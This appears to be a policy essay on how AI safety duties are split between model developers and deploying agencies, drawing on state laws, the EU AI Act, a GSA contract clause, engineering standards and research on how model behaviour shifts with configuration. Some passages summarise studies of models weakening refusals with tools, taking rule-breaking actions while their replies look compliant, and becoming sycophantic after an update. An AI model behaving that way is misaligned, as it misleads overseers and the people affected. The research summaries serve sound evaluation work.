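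Supporters of developer responsibility can reply that usage policies, monitoring and documentation reduce the developer's uncertainty about how its model is used. A usage policy forbids some uses and sets conditions on others. For example, a developer might allow its model to assist with benefit decisions only if a qualified person reviews each one. If customers follow the policy, the developer has fewer uses to consider. But the developer would find it hard to know whether an officer read the whole file or only glanced at the summary before clicking "reviewed".

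Monitoring works well when the danger is visible in the text. A developer that hosts its model can scan requests for attempts to write ransomware and close the accounts responsible. It cannot do this once customers download the weights and run the model themselves. Monitoring is also much less useful for the benefits assistant, because a request to summarise a medical file is routine. The summary would look routine too, unless someone compared it with all 300 pages, and even then the developer would not know whether the missing letter mattered to the claim.

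Documentation helps the deployer more directly. If the developer warns that the model tends to lose details from the middle of long files, the agency can split its files and test whether that solves the problem. But the developer can only warn about weaknesses it has found, and the warning is useful only if it reaches someone at the agency who acts on it.

The reply is convincing for hazards that are similar in every deployment, such as help with weapons, recognisable malware and weaknesses that appear in most tasks. A benefits agency would waste its money testing whether its assistant can design a virus. But the reply doesn't cover errors that depend on the agency's own files, faults between the model and the search tool that feeds it, or officers who stop reading the files because the summaries are usually good. In all these cases the model may be working just as the developer described.

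Some hazards depend on both the model and its configuration, especially with agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. Reed and colleagues point out that the user sets an agent's goal but the agent chooses the means, which can include using other software and recruiting other AI systems. A developer can measure how good a model is at finding security flaws. But the agency decides whether to connect the model to its payment system, which could turn a skill that is harmless in a drafting tool into a serious risk.

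### When compliance looks like clearance

None of these laws is an off-the-shelf exemption. California's and New York's laws both provide that their duties add to those in other laws and do not relieve anyone of those other duties. The New York provision covers "any party", which includes deployers (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026).

The laws could still have the same effect as an exemption if deployers treat a developer's compliance as clearance for their own use. A purchasing form might include checkboxes for whether the developer publishes a safety framework and, from 2028, has passed an independent audit. The benefits agency could tick both boxes before testing the assistant on any claims.

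The audit is especially easy to misread. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and reports, so a developer could pass even if its model left out one letter in ten. An official who sees the words "independently audited" may still assume that someone has checked the product.

An agency that relied on such an audit would have little recourse under these laws. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois law expressly rules out private lawsuits, as New York's does, and in California only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the rules on frameworks and reports. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. The agency might still have a claim under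 its contract or ordinary liability law.

Fine-tuning can leave a model without any relevant report. Suppose the software firm trains the model further on old benefit claims, so its weights no longer match those the developer tested. Under California's definition, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power, and a small firm's fine-tuning would use far less. The firm would therefore probably not have to publish a report on the altered model, and the developer might not know it existed.

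A federal agency could also find less public information about a special government edition than about the ordinary model. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If such a contract required the developer to keep the edition's details secret, it could override the law's duty to publish a report. The agency could still negotiate to receive the information privately, but other buyers and the people whose claims the model helped decide would not see it.

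## The case for dividing the duty through written assumptions

Under the fourth position, the developer writes down the conditions under which its safety claims hold. These conditions are called assumptions of use, and the integrator or deployer confirms that its use meets each one. If it doesn't meet one, both sides know where more work is needed. Car makers and their suppliers already work this way.

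### Designing a part before there is a car

Under ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, engineers normally start with a particular function of a particular vehicle. They list the ways it could fail dangerously and rate each hazard by how bad the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. The rating sets a level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development.

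A supplier that wants to sell the same controller to six car makers can't start by analysing the vehicle, because it doesn't have one. The standard calls such a part a "safety element out of context" and lets the supplier assume the context.

Suppose the part controls an electric parking brake. The supplier assumes a use, such as cars of up to 1,800 kg parked on slopes of up to 20%. It then assumes the safety requirements such a car would place on the part, for example that the brake must never engage by itself at speed, and the level that applies to each requirement. It also makes assumptions about the rest of the car, perhaps that another unit provides a reliable speed signal and that a separate circuit restarts the controller if it freezes. The supplier designs the part to fit these assumptions, tests it, and gives the car maker the part, the evidence and the list of assumptions.

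The car maker analyses the hazards of its actual vehicle and compares the results with the list. A 1,600 kg car with the restart circuit meets both assumptions, but a 2,100 kg electric version does not meet the first. The car maker then has to reopen the analysis and work out whether the mismatch matters. It might show that the brake holds the heavier car with enough margin and record why. Otherwise it has to change the car, have the supplier change the part, or buy a different one.

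This method doesn't lower the standard for parts that many customers buy. The supplier must do all the work required for the level it assumed, and evidence for level B isn't enough on its own to support a level D function. The car maker can also see the conditions, as can an aircraft integrator using a reusable software component. A medical-device maker, by contrast, may never read its supplier's master file.

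### Safety manuals

IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants, requires a supplier that claims its component complies to provide a safety manual and to have evidence for its claims. For hardware, the manual covers how the component can fail, how often it does, and how often the owner needs to test it. For software, it covers the configuration the claims apply to, known faults, limits on connections to other software, and what the integrator needs to know to install the component properly.

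A safety manual describes the component, while the automotive method starts from a hypothetical vehicle. If a pressure sensor's manual gives a failure rate based on yearly tests, a plant that tests every three years can recalculate the rate. The same manual can serve a refinery and a paper mill, but each has to decide whether the sensor is good enough for its own use.

A developer that wants to publish a meaningful failure rate for a foundation model has to assume a use first, as the brake supplier does. The manual may look like the better precedent because a model also has many uses, but a model has no general failure rate that a buyer could adjust in the way the manual describes. How often a model drops an important letter depends on the length of the file, the quality of the scans and what counts as important.

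### Five assumptions for a hosted model

An assumption is useful only if somebody could find it to be false. Developers often advise customers to use a model "with appropriate human oversight", which a deployer cannot confirm or refute because almost any arrangement could count as appropriate.

Suppose a developer claims that its model omits an important fact from fewer than 1% of summaries. The developer could attach these five assumptions to the claim. The numbers are invented.

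| Assumption of use | How the benefits agency could check it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Every request goes to the dated version named in the test report | Compare the version name returned with each answer | Any other name in the log |
| Each request contains at most 100 pages of English text, with at least 98% of the words legible to software | Measure a random sample of claim files | A 300-page file, or many handwritten letters |
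| Nobody with an interest in the result wrote any of the text | List who sends documents to the file | A letter from the claimant |
| The model can read files but cannot send messages or change records | Inspect its permissions and have it try to alter a test record | A successful alteration |
| Before each decision, an officer with authority to overrule the summary reads the medical evidence | Remove a letter from some practice summaries and count how many officers notice | Officers who decide without noticing |

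The agency would not meet the second and third assumptions, because claim files are often long and claimants write part of them. It could still use the model by splitting each file into parts of 100 pages, but it would then have to test whether the model misses facts that matter only in combination. It can't stop claimants from writing letters, so it would also need test results, from the developer or its own trials, on documents that try to influence the summary. Measuring a sample of files might take an afternoon, and the agency would learn of both problems before it handled the first claim.

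The fourth assumption is the easiest to check. The first is almost as easy, although a matching version name doesn't prove that the weights are the same. The fifth is the hardest, because an officer may open a file without reading it, or read carefully during an exercise but skim when busy.

### How far the EU AI Act goes

The EU AI Act comes fairly close to this method for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. In the benefits example, the software firm is the "provider", the Act's term for the organisation that puts a system on the market under its own name. The firm must supply instructions for use, which serve much the same purpose as a list of assumptions. They must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight it needs.

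Under Article 26, the agency, as deployer, must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If it controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

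The agency's duty differs from the car maker's mainly in lacking a line-by-line check before use. Article 26 requires the agency to follow the instructions, but not to record evidence that each condition held on the first day. A public body must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before it first uses such a system, and it could include the check in that assessment.

Under Article 25, an integrator, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of three things. The first is putting its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. The second is substantially modifying a high-risk system that stays high-risk. The third is changing the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

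The third situation matters most for off-the-shelf AI. If a European agency bought a general chatbot and used it to assess benefit claims, the agency could become the provider of a high-risk system without changing the model's weights. It would then have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and assess conformity with the Act. These duties are nearly the opposite of a purchasing exemption. The agency might argue that it hasn't changed the chatbot's purpose, because the chatbot was sold for any purpose. It might also rely on an exception for systems that only do preparatory work and pose no significant risk, but that exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

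Article 25 also requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one and give it the necessary information and reasonably expected technical access, unless the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, access and help that the provider needs. That agreement would be the natural place to state assumptions of use. The paragraph exempts most free and open-source components but not general-purpose models, so a firm that downloads a model's weights would appear to need an agreement with a publisher it has never dealt with.

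Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, can itself become a model provider. As an indicative rule, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The firm's duties as a model provider cover only the modification.

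Training a model further on old benefit claims would fall far below the threshold, as it would under California's law. The software firm would still be the provider of the high-risk system, but it wouldn't have to document a new model. The threshold measures how much computing the firm did, not how much the model's behaviour changed. An assumption that the weights are the ones the developer tested would work better, because any fine-tuning would make it false and reopen the analysis.

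Articles 25 and 26 are among the high-risk rules that the Omnibus postponed. These rules will apply from December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as assessing benefit claims, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The compute threshold, which concerns the duties of model developers, already applies.

### GSA's clause for language models

In the United States, GSA has tried to divide responsibility by contract, through clause 552.239-7001. It published a first draft in March 2026, a second in June and a final version in the autumn.

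The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) made the contractor responsible for every "service provider" that supplied, operated or licensed the AI, even those with no contract with the government. A software firm with twenty employees could have been responsible for one of the world's largest AI developers. The draft also banned foreign AI and barred systems from refusing work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. One of its better terms let the government test the system "as deployed and configured for government users", which would have covered the agency's instructions and documents as well as the model.

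In June, GSA published a revision for comment. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revision split suppliers into four roles. A developer designs, trains or makes available the model. A system operator hosts and runs it. A system integrator selects it and adapts it to a particular use, including through standing instructions, document sources and safeguards. A service provider delivers the finished application to government users. Each role had its own flow-down, a companion clause that the main contractor passes down to its suppliers. A company with several roles would have had a clause for each.

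According to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026), the contractor could show diligence by passing these terms down or by getting signed attestations that its suppliers had complied. An attestation assures the buyer that the supplier has met the buyer's terms, whereas an assumption of use states what the buyer has to do for the supplier's claims to hold. The four roles also didn't include the deployer. The agency's own duties came from OMB's memos, and no document connected them to what the suppliers had tested.

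| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | AI capabilities in general | Language models that process government data, except embedded or incidental ones | Language models that the government buys and uses with its data, including those in productivity tools |
| Suppliers behind the contractor | The contractor answers for all of them | Four roles, each with a flow-down clause | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data |
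| Duty on truthfulness | "Commercial efforts" | The contractor must "ensure" it | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Notice that a change has made the system worse | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |

The June draft exempted AI embedded in common commercial products and any language model whose function was incidental to the main purpose of the purchase. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* pointed out that the draft did not define "incidental." Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) warned in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the clause might cover a consultant who ran government data through a chatbot while preparing a report, even if the contract had nothing to do with AI.

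The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of firms that sell commercial products to the government, asked whether business software with an AI assistant counted as a "common" product. It also noted that many products call a model over the internet instead of embedding one, though the risk is the same. It wanted GSA to exempt all of these products. Treating the two kinds differently was inconsistent, but GSA could equally have resolved this by covering both.

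Integrators objected that they could not get what the clause required of them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that large developers sell on standard terms and do not accept extra clauses or sign attestations for individual customers. An integrator might learn of a model change only from the developer's release notes, yet the draft required 30 days' notice before any planned material change. The Coalition accepted that integrators could document their own work, including their instructions to the model, their checks on document retrieval and their samples of the model's output. For everything else, it wanted integrators to be able to rely on what developers publish.

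Developers and publishers of open models also objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's argument that a company publishing weights for anyone to download may never handle government data or have any relationship with the government. It also reports Palantir's complaint that a platform company shouldn't have to answer for models it doesn't control. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The contractors' association PSC (2026) also called the flow-down duties for open-weight developers unworkable.

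Each objection is reasonable by itself, but if GSA had accepted both in full, the contract would have made neither the integrator nor the developer answerable for the model. Written assumptions can avoid this gap without requiring the integrator to vouch for how the model was trained or the developer to vouch for how it is used. The developer would have to publish assumptions specific enough to check.

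The coalition also made the more practical suggestion that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading developers and publish a list of those that accept. GSA has far more bargaining power than a small integrator, and one negotiation could replace hundreds. The terms could include a set of assumptions for common government uses.

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking, so contracting officers could use it even before it became mandatory in October. The agency still plans a formal rulemaking with public comment, but Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reported in October that it had given no dates. GSA also planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of government-wide contracts on November 6, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

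The four role definitions are gone. The contractor now passes the clause down only to subcontractors that handle government data and that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a model in the product. This follows Nvidia's advice, which Will quotes, that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." A developer that hosts its model may therefore still be covered, while one that only publishes weights probably isn't. The principle makes sense for confidentiality, the clause's main subject, but less sense for accuracy, because a developer that never sees a claim file has still influenced how often its model drops a letter.

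GSA also replaced the June exceptions. The clause now expressly covers document and productivity tools if a language model is a material feature and government data passes through it. It doesn't apply when only the contractor uses the model internally, or when the government doesn't use that part of the product. GSA's clause could therefore cover a word processor's summariser that M-25-22 exempts, giving the agency some contractual rights that the memo wouldn't.

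Two of the final terms bear on written assumptions. The first applies when meeting the clause's requirements depends on how someone configures and deploys the model, and it obliges the contractor to provide guidance, documentation and the technical means to meet them. This is the closest the clause comes to a list of assumptions, though it concerns compliance with the clause and not whether the model suits benefit claims. The second, on truthfulness, is less helpful. It requires reasonable efforts to make the model prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty, but it implies no error rate or particular use, so an agency has no standard to check its own files against.

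The clause also takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, as *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains. If a developer states its assumptions only in those terms, a contract may override some of them. The override can change what the agency is allowed to do, but it can't make the model reliable outside the conditions in which the developer tested it. Assumptions of use therefore belong with the test results, where contract negotiations can't remove them.

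### Whether the list can be complete

A list of assumptions protects people only if it includes the conditions that matter and the deployer can confirm them. A list for a parking brake nearly meets both requirements, because the brake has one function, engineers have studied brakes for more than a century, and anyone can weigh a car.

A foundation model has no single job, and its developer discovers many of the conditions it depends on only by testing. Suppose the developer tested summaries on files with the oldest letter first but didn't write that condition down. If the agency's scanner puts the newest letter first, the summaries could leave out letters even though the agency satisfies all five written assumptions. Car makers can have the same problem with a part, which is one reason they also test the finished car. The agency can similarly test the assistant on old claims, which will show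 that letters are missing but may not show why.

The developer of a tool sold for any purpose may also be tempted to write assumptions that nobody can meet. "Not for decisions about people" would protect it from nearly every serious complaint, even if its sales staff were pitching the tool to benefits offices. Such a statement could also help the developer under the AI Act, because an original provider that clearly excludes high-risk uses may not have to help whoever later puts the system to one. But the Act also defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional and sales material, which would make it harder for a developer to disown a use that it advertises. Purchasing rules could go further and bar agencies from buying a product for a use that its assumptions exclude.

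Supporters of the method can reply that a developer could write a separate list for each common class of use, instead of one list for every possible use. Classes could include summarising long files for someone who will make a decision, answering the public's questions from a fixed set of documents, writing code that engineers will review, and changing records through connected tools. Each class would have its own tests, limits and assumptions. OMB has agreed on twenty common tasks for its inventory of AI uses, so a shared list seems feasible, though the categories would need to be narrower than OMB's because summarising a news report and summarising a medical file can't be in the same class.

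This reply is convincing for uses that many customers share. One set of tests on long medical files could serve every benefits agency, and each agency would only have to check how its own files and officers differ. For a use outside every class, the developer would make no claim. The deployer would then have to do all the testing itself, which may be a heavy burden, but it would know this and not mistake the developer's silence for approval.

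Keeping a use inside its class after deployment is harder. An officer who has read a summary can type "Does this person qualify?" into the same box, and the assistant will probably answer. The use has then changed from summarising to recommending, and the assumptions written for summaries no longer cover it. The brake controller's use can't change in this way. With an AI assistant, someone would have to restrict the questions it accepts or regularly read a sample of officers' questions.

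## Whether "unmodified" and "widely used" tell a buyer what it needs to know

Supporters of exemption rely on the facts that nobody has altered a commercial product for this buyer and that many other customers already use it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested the first by measuring how much a model's behaviour shifts when its weights stay fixed but something around them changes.

### New instructions for the same model

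The easiest change to make to a model is to add a paragraph of standing instructions. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of instruction, such as to answer directly, to refuse harmful requests or to ask when the request was unclear. They separately measured how well each model told harmful requests from harmless ones and how readily it refused requests of any kind, which a refusal rate combines. The instructions mainly changed how readily the models refused. All 13 refused more readily when told to put refusal first than when told to answer directly, but their ability to tell the requests apart depended mostly on the model. More detailed instructions made the models refuse more without making them better at choosing what to refuse.

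A developer's measurement of what a model can recognise may therefore stay fairly accurate under new instructions, but its figures for how often the model refuses or asks a question may not. The average shifts were modest, with instructions to refuse raising refusals from 15.5% to 20.8% of responses. The three frontier models in the study received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result is more reliable for the ten open models.

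Averages can hide large changes in a model's behavior. In *History Anchors* (2026), models chose among four actions in 100 scenarios, each with a record of three earlier harmful steps. With neutral instructions, four leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI never chose an unsafe action. When the researchers added one sentence about staying consistent with earlier conduct, the same models chose unsafe actions 91% to 98% of the time. The researchers designed the scenarios to elicit this effect, and few offices will meet anything like them. But "follow our past practice" is an ordinary instruction for a manager to write, and most people wouldn't think of it as modifying the product.

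Instructions to be careful may affect a model less than the people who write them hope. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined the internal processing of 17 models and found that instructions about persona or format changed it deeply, while safety instructions barely changed it. Deeper changes tended to have larger effects on behaviour. An agency might therefore change its assistant more by telling it to write in bullet points than by telling it to take care.

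### Documents, tools and task-splitting

Even harmless retrieved documents can change a model's behaviour. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without Wikipedia passages. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the passages, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate hardly changed. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model, its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and more than four-fifths of those unsafe answers came with passages that contained nothing harmful.

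Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, repeated part of this work on five open models and controlled which documents each model was given. All five gave more unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful information. Documents that were only on the same topic made Qwen-2.5-7B less safe, but three of the other models gave unsafe answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Qwen was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe with on-topic ones, so a buyer who compared the models only without documents could have picked the wrong one.

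Connecting a model to tools seems to weaken refusals more consistently. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares harmful requests in plain chat with similar requests to models that have tools. The models, from five families, refused between 44% and 76% of the chat requests but often failed to refuse the tool versions. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports the same pattern on three benchmarks for models that handle images. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before anyone tells the model to use it. An administrator who connects a tool may therefore change how the assistant responds before any staff ask it to use that tool. A reviewer who reads only the assistant's replies could miss the problem, because *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment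 in LLM Agents* (2026) found that a model can take actions that break the rules even when its replies comply.

Not every addition matters this much. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 scored tests of six leading models. Gringras ran each model directly and through three kinds of scaffold, which is software that organises a model's work into steps. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a task into parts and then combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Some of that drop comes from the test rather than the model, because splitting the tasks removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions.

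The average also masked opposite effects on different models. On a test of flattery, splitting the task lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A benefits agency that cuts 300-page files into sections would be using this kind of scaffold, and it could not tell from the average, or from another model's result, whether its own summaries would get better or worse.

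Nearly all these experiments count refusals, flattery or unsafe answers, and none counts letters missing from a medical summary, so the agency cannot use their figures. But they do show that a model's behaviour can change when its weights have not, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

### Updates under the same name

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that the GPT-4o model had become unusually agreeable. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) recounts that OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. The model kept the name GPT-4o throughout. An agency that used it as sold had an unmodified product before, during and after the episode, but any test it ran in March did not cover the version its staff were using in late April.

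A larger change followed that year. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two sets of tests on GPT-5, both run through the same API name. In mid-August, just after launch, GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in long conversations. By early October the ratio had reversed. Different teams ran the two sets, which could explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it, because GPT-4o scored about the same both times.

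A model's answers can also vary when nobody has changed the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. A deployer that reruns its tests needs to know how much answers ordinarily vary before it can recognise an update.

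The fault may also lie outside the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a case in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests to a hosted service, and corrupted output contained stray characters.

The Pentagon has argued that a supplier's continuing control over a model is dangerous. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block functions the department considered authorised. Anthropic disagrees with the decision, and a federal judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally in a parallel case. But given its own reasoning, the Pentagon would find it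 hard to argue that knowing a model is unmodified on the day of sale is enough to know how it will behave a year later.

### What pinning a version fixes

Developers commonly offer a model under two kinds of name. An alias, such as "gpt-4o", points to whichever version the developer currently chooses. A snapshot, often the same name with a date attached, is meant to be a fixed version, and requesting it is called pinning. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) classifies failing to pin as a programming fault, because the model behind an alias can change while the customer's own code stays the same. A customer that pins can test a new version before moving to it, much as the FDA advises device makers to do when a component changes.

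Buyers cannot always pin a model version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and services of nine developers. Five documented snapshots that a customer could pin, and two published which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. No developer with a consumer chatbot disclosed which snapshot was running it. An agency with ordinary chatbot licences, the most off-the-shelf arrangement, therefore cannot tell which version its staff are using or keep them on it.

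| What might change or go wrong | Does pinning help? |
|---|---|
| The developer points an alias at a new version | Yes |
| The developer changes the filters or software around the model | Not reliably |
| The integrator rewrites its instructions or adds documents and tools | No |
| The developer retires the version | No, though a published date gives time to prepare |
| The pinned version has a fault that a later one corrects | No, the customer keeps the fault until it moves |
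| The model being served is not the one in the safety report | No, the customer has only the developer's word |

A model's behaviour can change even when its name and weights stay the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes repeated tests of a Claude model under a fixed name, for which Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration. Between runs, one part of the measured bias halved while a related part stayed exactly the same, and the model began refusing two questions it had previously answered. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". An agency that tracked only an overall score could have missed the change.

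Ristea and Mavroudis looked at the same problem from the supplier's side. OpenAI returns a short code with its answers to identify the system configuration that produced them. Over two months, the researchers collected 69,600 observations for six model names, and none of the names, even those with dates, corresponded to a stable configuration. A customer therefore cannot take a dated name as proof that the answers stayed the same, although a new code does not prove that they changed, since an engineer may only have updated server software.

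None of the nine developers Abraham and Bucknall examined gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the developer's published safety evaluation. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, which hosts other firms' models, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so a customer can check that it is getting the version it tested. Two agencies can also buy the same model and get different refusals depending on the host, because Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

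### Whether a chatbot's record would count in aviation

Wide use is an argument from experience, and aviation has worked out when experience counts as evidence. The aviation standard DO-178B let an applicant use service history as evidence towards some of its objectives. *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the FAA, explains what that history has to contain, and a popular chatbot has trouble meeting each of the requirements.

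| Condition | What an aviation engineer would ask | A popular chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Similar operation | Did earlier users rely on the same functions, with similar training and procedures? | Most users write, search or chat. Few summarise medical files for someone deciding a claim |
| Similar environment | Did it run with similar equipment, connections and inputs? | Other customers have different instructions, documents and tools |
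| Stable configuration | Which version produced each failure, and what has changed since? | Versions and filters change, often without notice |
| Reliable problem reporting | Did users notice failures and report them, and did the supplier record them all? | A user who never sees the missing letter has nothing to report |
| Enough time | Did the relevant function run often enough? | The total is enormous, but nobody outside knows the figure for one task |

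The conditions on operation and environment come from failures of products that had performed well in earlier roles. The Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself after its builders reused alignment software from Ariane 4. One function in that software kept running after lift-off because of a launch sequence that the new rocket no longer used, and an error in it set off the chain of failures. The designers of the Patriot missile system expected it to run for hours at a time against aircraft, but at Dhahran it had been running for days against missiles, and the accumulated drift in its clock crippled it.

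Ferrell and Ferrell give an example that could also apply to chatbots. A product may have 10,000 copies in use, of which only ten do work similar to the proposed use. An engineer estimating the failure rate has to work from those ten. The unit of time matters for the same reason, since total flight hours greatly overstate the use of a function that operates only during landing.

Problem reports are just as easy to misread. Users find a way around a fault and stop reporting it, and a supplier may not record a problem again after the first report. Some software produces a wrong result without showing an error message, as a summariser does when it drops a letter. Suppliers may also fix a minor fault that many customers report before a dangerous one that few do. The benefits agency would be one of those few, and a developer with hundreds of millions of other users could take a long time to reach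 its complaint.

Aviation engineers have made little use of service history. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience in Airborne Systems*, found that most paths through the detailed criteria ended in discarding the service record. In their view, certification projects at the time considered hardware experience to some extent at the low Level D but did not consider software history. They proposed a simpler scheme that requires a description of how the product behaves and more than one flight hour at Level D or more than a million at Level A. The scheme is a research proposal, not FAA policy.

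### How many clean trials a claim needs

A short calculation shows how much a clean record can prove. Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one trial, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. After n clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

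(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np is about 3, and the bound is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A tester would need about 30,000 representative files with no failures to show that an assistant drops an important letter from fewer than one summary in 10,000. With one failure, the tester would need about 47,000 files. Aviation cannot rely on flight hours alone for the same reason. Under the rule, a million hours without a failure puts the upper bound at about three failures per million hours, whereas regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than one per billion hours.

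The 3/n bound applies only when the n trials resemble the task in question. Suppose a chatbot has handled a billion chats, and one in a million of them summarised a long medical file for an official. The relevant record is then 1,000 trials, and if none of them failed, the bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% rather than three in a billion.

The formula also assumes that somebody would have noticed each failure. If users notice and report only one missing letter in a hundred, then after 1,000 summaries without a complaint, the 0.3% bound covers only reported omissions, and the true rate could be as high as 30%. These figures are invented, but the agency has no real ones, because it doesn't know how many comparable summaries the chatbot has written or how many of them anyone checked.

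The trials also may not be independent or involve the same model. A thousand files from one clinic, all in the same layout, will tend to succeed or fail together. The count of trials restarts with each new model, which leaves little record to rely on under the Pentagon's 30-day fielding target.

### Where wide use is good evidence

Defenders of exemption are right about a large class of functions, such as spell-checking in a word processor. The writer sees a suggested spelling at once and ignores it if it is wrong. Offices use the feature in much the same way, and the worst likely result is a misspelt word. The fact that millions of users keep it switched on is real evidence that it works, and an agency would waste money by running its own trial. Ferrell and Ferrell likewise consider service history easiest to use for relatively simple, less critical systems whose new operating conditions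 are close to their previous ones.

Wide use is also good at exposing faults that anyone can see, such as outages, crashes and lost files. The flattering GPT-4o update was at least partly this kind of fault. So many users noticed the odd answers that OpenAI reversed the change within days, while an agency's annual test would have taken much longer to catch it.

A buyer needs to know whether the person using the output can see that it is wrong, and a product's popularity does not show this. An officer who asks for a draft letter and reads it before signing will catch most of the mistakes, but may be unable to catch any in a translation from a language he or she doesn't read. If a summary leaves out a specialist's letter, an officer who has just read the whole file will probably notice, but one who reads the summary in place of the file will not.

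## Whether the developer's tests predict results in the deployer's setting

A buyer who can't rely on a product's popularity might still rely on the developer's published test results. Those results are useful only if a model that does well in the tests also does well in the buyer's office, and AI safety researchers disagree about how well the tests predict that.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One of their examples is a phishing email that only mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. They think the view that safety is a property of the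 model has lasted because it would conveniently let a company establish a model's safety before release and be liable only if that guarantee failed.

Their claim is narrower than the title suggests, because the essay is mainly about misuse and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is people relying on flawed medical or legal advice. The case of the benefits assistant that drops a specialist's letter is closer to flawed advice than to phishing.

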